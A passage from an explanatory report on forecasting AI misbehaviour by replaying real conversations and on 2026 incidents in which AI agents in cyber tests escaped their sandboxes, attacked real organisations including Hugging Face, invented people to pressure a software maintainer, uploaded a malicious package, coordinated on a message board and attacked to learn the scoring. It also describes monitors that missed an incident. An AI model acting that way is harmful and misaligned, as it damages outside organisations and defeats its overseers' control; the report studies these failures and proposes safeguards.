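The researchers compared the replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was to use OpenAI's usual set of "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

For forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that content, so the prompts could not predict a direction, which is the same problem IIHS had with its old tests. Predicting these cases is a real advantage of the replay, but including them makes the prompts look worse than they were at predicting other kinds of content.

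The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and about 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

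The replay was closer than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). The score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them decided the result. The replay lost more on made-up facts alone than its total deficit, and gained nearly as much on lying about tools.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only three of the nine more stable ones. This suggests the replay is most useful when rates have changed. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer cannot choose in advance to use the replay for those behaviours and the old rates for the rest.

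After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues also found two errors in their registered figures. In one, they had miscopied the previous model's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured the replay, and they report the results before and after correcting them. In the comparison with the challenging prompts, the corrections raised the p-value for the rate forecasts from 0.006 to 0.047. They say readers should not treat the corrected result as confirmation, even though it is below the usual limit of 0.05.

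### Why the largest errors came from the set-up

The errors could have come from users asking a new model for different things, or from the replay set-up. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. Because the requests were the same as in production, any remaining difference from production had to come from the set-up. The researchers also compared these replays with replays of the older conversations, which isolated the effect of the requests.

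Differences between the test set-up and production caused most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This makes sense if people's requests change only gradually between releases a few months apart, whereas a difference in set-up can affect every reply.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that served real users. They have since replaced it. Tools were a more fundamental problem, because a web page or file that a model used in the original conversation may have changed by the time of the replay. Calculator hacking is a misuse of a tool, so a replay that handles the browser differently could easily suppress it.

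The problem is greater for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. To avoid letting an unreleased model act on live systems, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

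A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared simulated sessions with real ones to identify which were real. It picked the simulated session in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of this help, and in 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all of it. But the researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the simulator may have adapted to that particular judge.

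### Whether the model could recognise the replay

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, searched the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model was being graded or overseen.

| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
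|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

On all three measures, the replay is far closer to production than to the tests. The production transcripts that the model classified as tests came mostly from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school work. The ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to write a file called solution.py.

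A model might still be able to recognise a replay. The researchers asked whether each transcript looked like a test, but never asked the model to tell replayed chats from live ones. A model might notice another clue, such as a user discussing last season's news as current. But for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, there is little sign that this happened, and recognising tests is unlikely to explain the large forecasting errors.

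### What the comparison left out

The chat forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. They also excluded requests from other companies' software and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Someone planning a crime may be more likely than most to use a temporary chat, and agents can do damage that a chat reply cannot. Good forecasts for the included traffic are therefore weak evidence about temporary chats or agents.

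OpenAI built the models, ran the forecasts and supplied the grader, but it also registered its forecasts publicly and published results that did not favour its method. Using the same grader before and after release is sensible, because a change of grader could look like a change in behaviour. But the comparison then tests only whether the replay predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly and the true rate would still be twice as high.

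Outsiders can do part of the check themselves. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its classifier cut-offs. Although the chats date from 2023 and 2024, forecasts based on them were typically within a factor of about three of what happened in production. The errors for the six behaviours most closely related to agents were about 37 times as large as for the others. Chats from those years contain little of the work that people now give to agents.

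### What zero failures can rule out

Some harms are so rare that a replay may not contain any examples. Suppose a harm occurs in a proportion p of replies. The chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the harm never appears in n replies, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

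For 100,000 trials, the limit is 3/100,000, or 0.003%. Even if no trial produces a harmful reply, the true rate could therefore be as high as one in about 33,000. In a service that gives ten million replies a day, that would be 300 harmful replies a day. This may be tolerable for mild insults, but it would be disastrous for usable weapon instructions.

The number of trials needed rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and it would take 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

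The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new type with at least ten examples in the 700,000 conversations. After they allowed for chance and for as many as ten new types, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 0.003%, the same as in the example above, although their sample was seven times as large.

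Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. This method needs a reliable estimate of how common those conversations are. It cannot reveal a failure that happens only when a model has a new tool, because none of the old conversations includes that tool.

### When a better score carries over

A developer may only need to know which of two models is safer. Machine-learning researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also have higher accuracy on different data. On a graph of the two scores, the models lie close to a line, so researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". Where this pattern holds, a developer can use a test to choose the more accurate model, even if both are less accurate in use than on the test.

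Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Salaudeen and Koyejo on when the pattern fails, which can happen when models learn a cue that accompanies the right answer in the data but not in use. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so a model could score well by detecting the tube rather than the collapsed lung.

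Suppose 80 of 100 collapsed lungs in the test set have a chest tube. One model detects every tube and nothing else, so it finds 80 cases. Another uses the appearance of the lung and finds 75, so it scores lower. In an emergency department, where no patient has a tube yet, the first model finds none and the second still finds 75%. No correction to the test scores could have predicted this reversal.

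Salaudeen and Koyejo found that many popular benchmarks for this kind of problem show accuracy on the line. They consider this a defect, because it means the data contain no misleading cue strong enough to lower the score of a model that relies on it. A developer who sees the pattern across ten models should therefore check whether the second dataset differs from the first in the ways that real use does. The eleventh model may also rely on a cue the others ignored, particularly if its developer trained it differently.

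The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in production 63.9% of the time. This is better than guessing, but a developer who used the replays to choose the safer model would choose wrong more than a third of the time.

### A procedure for checking forecasts

A developer can apply the same method to most tests whose harms are common enough to count:

1. Before release, write down a rate for each harm, the traffic it covers and the dates of the later measurement. Fix the grader and the scoring rule, and register all of this somewhere public. A developer who improves the method afterwards should keep the first forecast and publish both.
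2. Record at least one simple rival, such as no change from the previous model. Without it, a correlation of 0.91 is hard to interpret.
3. After release, measure the same harms in the same way. People should also check a sample of the grader's verdicts, including replies that it passed. IIHS used ten years of crash data for its side-test comparison, whereas OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 from one to three weeks after release.
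4. Publish the error for every harm, including the failures and any corrections. Replaying the new model on its own traffic then shows how much of the error came from the set-up.
5. Use the errors to set the margin for the next release. For GPT-5.4, the measured rate was more than twice the forecast for five of the 20 behaviours, and less than half of it for none, so all the largest errors were on the unsafe side. If OpenAI had required each forecast to be at least four times below a limit, 19 of the 20 behaviours would have stayed within their limits in production. Calculator hacking could still have exceeded its limit, and a margin large enough to cover it would have blocked many models that were safe.

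## Revising thresholds after operation contradicts them: the AI incidents of 2026

A safety margin can absorb ordinary forecasting errors, but it helps little when an event proves that an assumption behind the limit was false. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop, what to change and when it is safe to resume. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all faced that decision within nine days in July 2026, after each found that AI agents in its cyber tests had acted against real organisations.

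All three had switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public products to measure the models' full ability. This is a reasonable way to test a capability threshold, but it depends on a second limit, the most capable model that a given test environment can safely contain.

### What the testers had assumed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on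 an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had also set tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

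OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

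AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not expect them to use that access against real people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed assumption | The barriers would hold | There was no connection | Agents would stay within their task |
| First known activity | May in training, 26 June in ExploitGym | January | 25 July |
| Testers found that outsiders were affected | 20 July | 24 July, and August for the fourth incident | 28 July |

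A second testing organisation reported similar incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### What 10 runs out of 122 can show

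AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

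Ten runs in 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. These errors cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

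The same caution applies to comparing the models. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The runs show that models can deceive and attack real people without being asked to. They do not show how often the public products would do this, or how much those products' classifiers would have helped, because AISI had switched the classifiers off. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the challenge with the classifiers on, in a sealed copy of the websites involved.

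Anthropic's first search found one such run in about 23,500, so the AISI rate is nearly 2,000 times as high. The two rates measure different things, since many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection. The gap is so large that neither rate should be treated as a property of the model.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They repaired the flaws they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging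 Face's systems.

The monitor correctly raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but OpenAI had no rule that such an alert must stop the run. The July repair closed the known routes out of the sandbox, but nobody had shown that a capable model could not find another.

This timeline comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI set their scope and could redact any non-public information. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists the topics the agreement excluded, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why people let them continue.

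AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of discovering the problem. But it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own breach.

### Which limit failed

Anthropic's models broke into the three organisations using basic, well-known techniques, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether the company's capability thresholds are set at the right level. Stricter thresholds would not have prevented the break-ins, but checking the connection would have.

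The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence about capability. Agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in what OpenAI calls "hardened production environments", with no human directing them. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to many hardened, critical systems, whereas the breach involved only one company and parts of OpenAI's own network. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to one agent or to hundreds working together. METR found that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. A benchmark that scores agents separately would miss this, so developers should also test groups of agents that can share notes, inside a properly sealed environment.

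Anthropic also found no warning of misconduct this serious in its behavioural audits before release. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings simulated. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with edits that made the environment look more real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the connection would have been enough to fix an operational failure, but an alignment failure also requires training the model differently.

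Several safeguards did work. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. Anthropic also found that the classifiers on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

OpenAI reports that its production software and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That reduction may still not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did. If each of 20,000 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, 20 would be expected to do so. Cutting the chance by a factor of 100 would still leave an 18% chance that at least one does, and that agent may recruit others.

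OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the system, so this result is weak evidence that the system would catch another incident. Monitors that Anthropic tested on transcripts after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, like the model itself, to treat the environment as simulated.

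### Pauses and the conditions for restarting

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Some of those environments were still paused on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

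A pause only helps if something changes before work resumes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, as one did in Anthropic's own tests, the model has no instruction to follow.

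OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof that applied on 27 June. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting serious misconduct. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Mythos 5's package was online for an hour, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, so even a response within an hour can be too slow. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, and OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown. Automatic blocking will sometimes interrupt harmless tests, but that matters much less than refusing a customer, so the cut-off can be stricter than it is for public traffic.

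### Loosening a limit when it binds

Pauses cost developers money, which gives them a motive to relax any limit that requires one. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before the verdict on Mythos 5. The company called the change a clarification, but the timing invites suspicion that it was relaxing the limit for this reason. Its earlier decision to drop its sixfold safety buffer, on the grounds that nobody yet knew how large a buffer should be, invites the same suspicion.

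That reason is a fair objection to the number six but a poor argument for having no buffer. When nuclear analysts have few benchmark experiments, they deduct a larger margin and keep it until they have better data.

The events of the summer are some evidence on the other side. Both companies tightened their rules at considerable cost, and Anthropic replaced its first explanation with one that reflected worse on its models. But they did so in public, after real organisations had been breached, so their conduct is only a partial guide to what they would do if a limit delayed a product and nobody outside the company knew about it.

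A limit can also become looser without anyone rewriting it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. On 27 June, OpenAI still required agents to work in isolation, but a run that violated this requirement continued.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, 11 days after failing to rule out that Astra was Critical. It says the changes will extend its safeguards across training as well as deployment. Outsiders will be able to check whether the revision loosens the framework by seeing if the new text would still have required the restrictions on Astra.

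A developer could make changes to safety thresholds easier to trust by letting staff tighten a threshold immediately but requiring new evidence, an outside reviewer and a waiting period that covers the next release before they loosen one.

### A revision procedure

The developer should name the triggers for a revision, and the restriction each one imposes, before the tests begin. The table gives examples based on the incidents.

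| Trigger | Immediate restriction | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a forbidden connection | Stop every run on the same infrastructure | The most capable model available fails to escape from the repaired sandbox |
| Another developer reports a breach in a similar test | Disconnect similar tests from the internet | Staff have searched past runs and checked the sandbox |
| A more capable model arrives | Permissions granted for older models lapse | Staff repeat the containment checks with the new model |
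| Staff dismiss more than an agreed share of alerts | A second person must approve each dismissal | A blind review of a sample supports the dismissals |

One named person should have the authority to stop a run, and that person should not be responsible for finishing the test on time. OpenAI would have stopped ExploitGym in June under the first rule, and AISI would have disconnected its agents before 25 July under the second. Both rules would also stop some harmless work, so the developer should record how often that happens.

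The terms of an independent investigation are also best settled before an incident, when nobody knows what the investigation will find. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive and suggested legally requiring companies to accept an investigation when an incident exceeds a preset severity. That would bring AI closer to aviation, where safety boards investigated the 787 batteries without needing Boeing's consent.

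Anthropic should then use the investigators' findings to help set a new limit. It has built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are clearly better on this test, but Anthropic cannot tell from these rates where to put a cut-off. Only Mythos 5 took part in the known incidents, so Anthropic has just one data point linking a test result to real harm. The models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

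Anthropic could partly check the new test by designing it from three of its four incidents, then seeing whether it would have flagged the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth. Researchers would also need to run the test on models with no known incidents, since a test that flags every model cannot separate safe models from unsafe ones.

The revised limit should also have an expiry date, so that it does not stay in force after its evidence is out of date, as the fuel-tube limit has. AI developers replace their models within months, so permission to test without safeguards should lapse after a few months, or when a more capable model arrives, unless someone renews it on new evidence.
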